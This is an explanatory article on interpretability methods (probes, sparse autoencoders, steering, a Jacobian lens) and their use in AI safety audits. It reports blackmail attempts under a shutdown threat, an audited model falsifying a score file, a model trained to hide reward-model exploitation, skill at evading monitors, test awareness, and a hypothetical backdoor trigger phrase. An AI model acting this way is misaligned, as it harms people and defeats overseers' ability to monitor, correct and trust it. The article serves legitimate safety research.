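In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, but roughly two thirds never became active in a large sample of text. Some of the others responded to flaws in code, flattery, or the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

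This was far from a complete account of any complex ability. For example, the model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Lindsey and colleagues later traced some circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their account had large gaps. Partly random dictionaries also allow successful edits, so the bridge result shows that one direction was useful but doesn't show that the dictionary contained the model's true features.

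### How probes and steering vectors work

To build a linear probe that detects harmful requests, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on each request and record the activations, h, at one layer.
3. Fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that w·h + b is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.
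4. Test the probe on new requests, preferably of a different kind.

A *steering vector* changes the property instead of reading it. The simplest way to make one is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it).

The researcher then adds αv to the activations during a later run, where α sets the strength. The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts share but keeps every difference between them, so if all the harmful requests were in English and all the harmless ones in French, the vector would partly encode language.

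Both methods can work in an entangled model because overlaps between features are usually small. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference was about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A probe with its cutoff at 0.5 would make a mistake only if the interference were more than three times its typical size, which happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases if interference follows a bell curve. Steering with a strength of 4 would typically shift any other feature by only about 0.06. A full decomposition is much harder because it has to find every direction, including the rare ones, and explain how they affect one another.

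Neither probing nor steering explains how the model computes a property, and some properties may have no convenient direction. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict from a model's internals whether it solved a mathematics problem robustly, meaning it would also solve altered versions. On an open model with 8 billion parameters, the baseline probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%.

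### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders are better than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model much smaller than the leading production models. They reported the results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder latent could not fit even its training examples. With about 20 latents, it fit them but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

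The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder can help researchers notice a property that nobody thought to label.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to character traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. An automated procedure takes a description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. It then takes the model's average activations when responding under the encouraging instructions and subtracts the average under the discouraging ones. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are publicly available but small.

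Activations along these vectors at the end of a prompt predicted how strongly the trait would appear in the response, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.83. The vectors also helped prevent unwanted changes during finetuning. Chen and colleagues steered the model towards a bad trait while finetuning it on data that encouraged that trait, then removed the steering. Because the steering already supplied the trait, the weights needed to change less to fit the data.

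### Reading unspoken words in Claude

Researchers must choose a property before they can build a probe or steering vector for it. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The paper applies the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All three are production models, and Anthropic has not published their sizes.

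To test whether the model uses the words the lens finds, researchers swapped one word for another in the model's activations. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose the activations measure 3 along the "spider" direction and 0.2 along the "ant" direction, and the two directions are at right angles. The swap changes these values to 0.2 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8.

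Across 50 two-step questions, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals typically took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it contains a trace of "6", in which case both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

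The lens directions explain at most a tenth of the variation in the activations but account for most of the causal effect. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 28%, and on 6% when they also kept the relevant lens directions at their original values.

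Several computations can use the same direction. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

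In a production model, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgments. This is evidence of some modularity in function, but not in wiring. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that these directions run through the same units that carry the rest of the model's information. The researchers also do not claim that the remaining processing divides into modules.

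Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the evidence for a shared working memory compelling, but reports that on some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms, since the lens can show that "spider" is present but not how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider".

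### From readings to safety tests

The lens has helped researchers interpret a safety test. In the test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising a test.

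The researchers therefore removed the directions for about 30 such words. The model then said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. In most runs it still refused to blackmail, often on ethical grounds, but it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). The removed words included "scenario" and "experiment", so the edit may have affected more than the recognition of tests. Researchers who only read the model's output, without making this edit, would have missed the blackmail attempts.

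Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to conceal this, so there was some ground truth to test the lens against. The lens found "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It found neither word in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. As in a toy experiment, the researchers knew what to look for, but the model was a full language model.

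The lens has also been useful on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". The edited file already revealed the behaviour, so the lens mainly helped to interpret it.

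Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and warns that it will miss important things and raise false alarms. Its developers say that they cannot make sense of some readings, and that a bad behaviour the model has practised enough might bypass the lens directions.

### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic now regularly examines its models' internals in its safety assessments and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In April 2026, it used a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview's network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b*, another summary, an automated system also used such latents to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts for deception and cheating. Such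 monitoring uses the latents as separate detectors, so it does not require the autoencoder's whole dictionary to be correct.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model, and Fable is the one open to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them places this analysis in a section on how far to trust the safety assessment. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a reason to look beyond its written reasoning.

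The next version, released in November as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, shows that such readings can be hard to use. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The blackmail experiment had measured such an effect by removing the signal and rerunning the test.

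Companies can also use steering on customers' requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to use steering to limit the model's help with developing rival frontier models, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that after strong criticism, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours and instead visibly switched users to a weaker model. The episode shows that developers consider steering practical in a production model, but not how well it works.

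### Is partial understanding enough?

Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" approach, which judges interpretability by its usefulness on specific safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism. They say it is still unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

Proponents of the pragmatic approach prefer a detector that catches some deception now to a complete explanation that may never arrive. Their main argument is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. They can compare a probe with other detectors on new examples, as the DeepMind team did, and drop whichever does worse. Nobody has a comparable test for a full decomposition of a production model. Researchers also have little time. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on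 November 9, so an audit that takes a year would finish too late to help decide whether to release a model.

The ambitious approach aims to find behaviour that detectors can miss. Suppose a model writes secure code unless a prompt contains a phrase that no auditor has thought of. A probe trained on ordinary deception may not respond to this behaviour, and the Jacobian lens shows only what is active on the prompts that auditors try. If none of those prompts contains the phrase, both can give a clean result on a dangerous model. A complete decomposition must account for all the weights, including those that respond to the phrase, so it could in principle reveal the behaviour before anything triggers it.

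No existing decomposition lets auditors reliably certify that even a small model has no hidden behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a four-layer model was only partly faithful. Their method also learns from text which parts matter, so a mechanism that the text never triggers could remain among the parts without a readable description. The argument for a full account is still a reason to keep working on decomposition.
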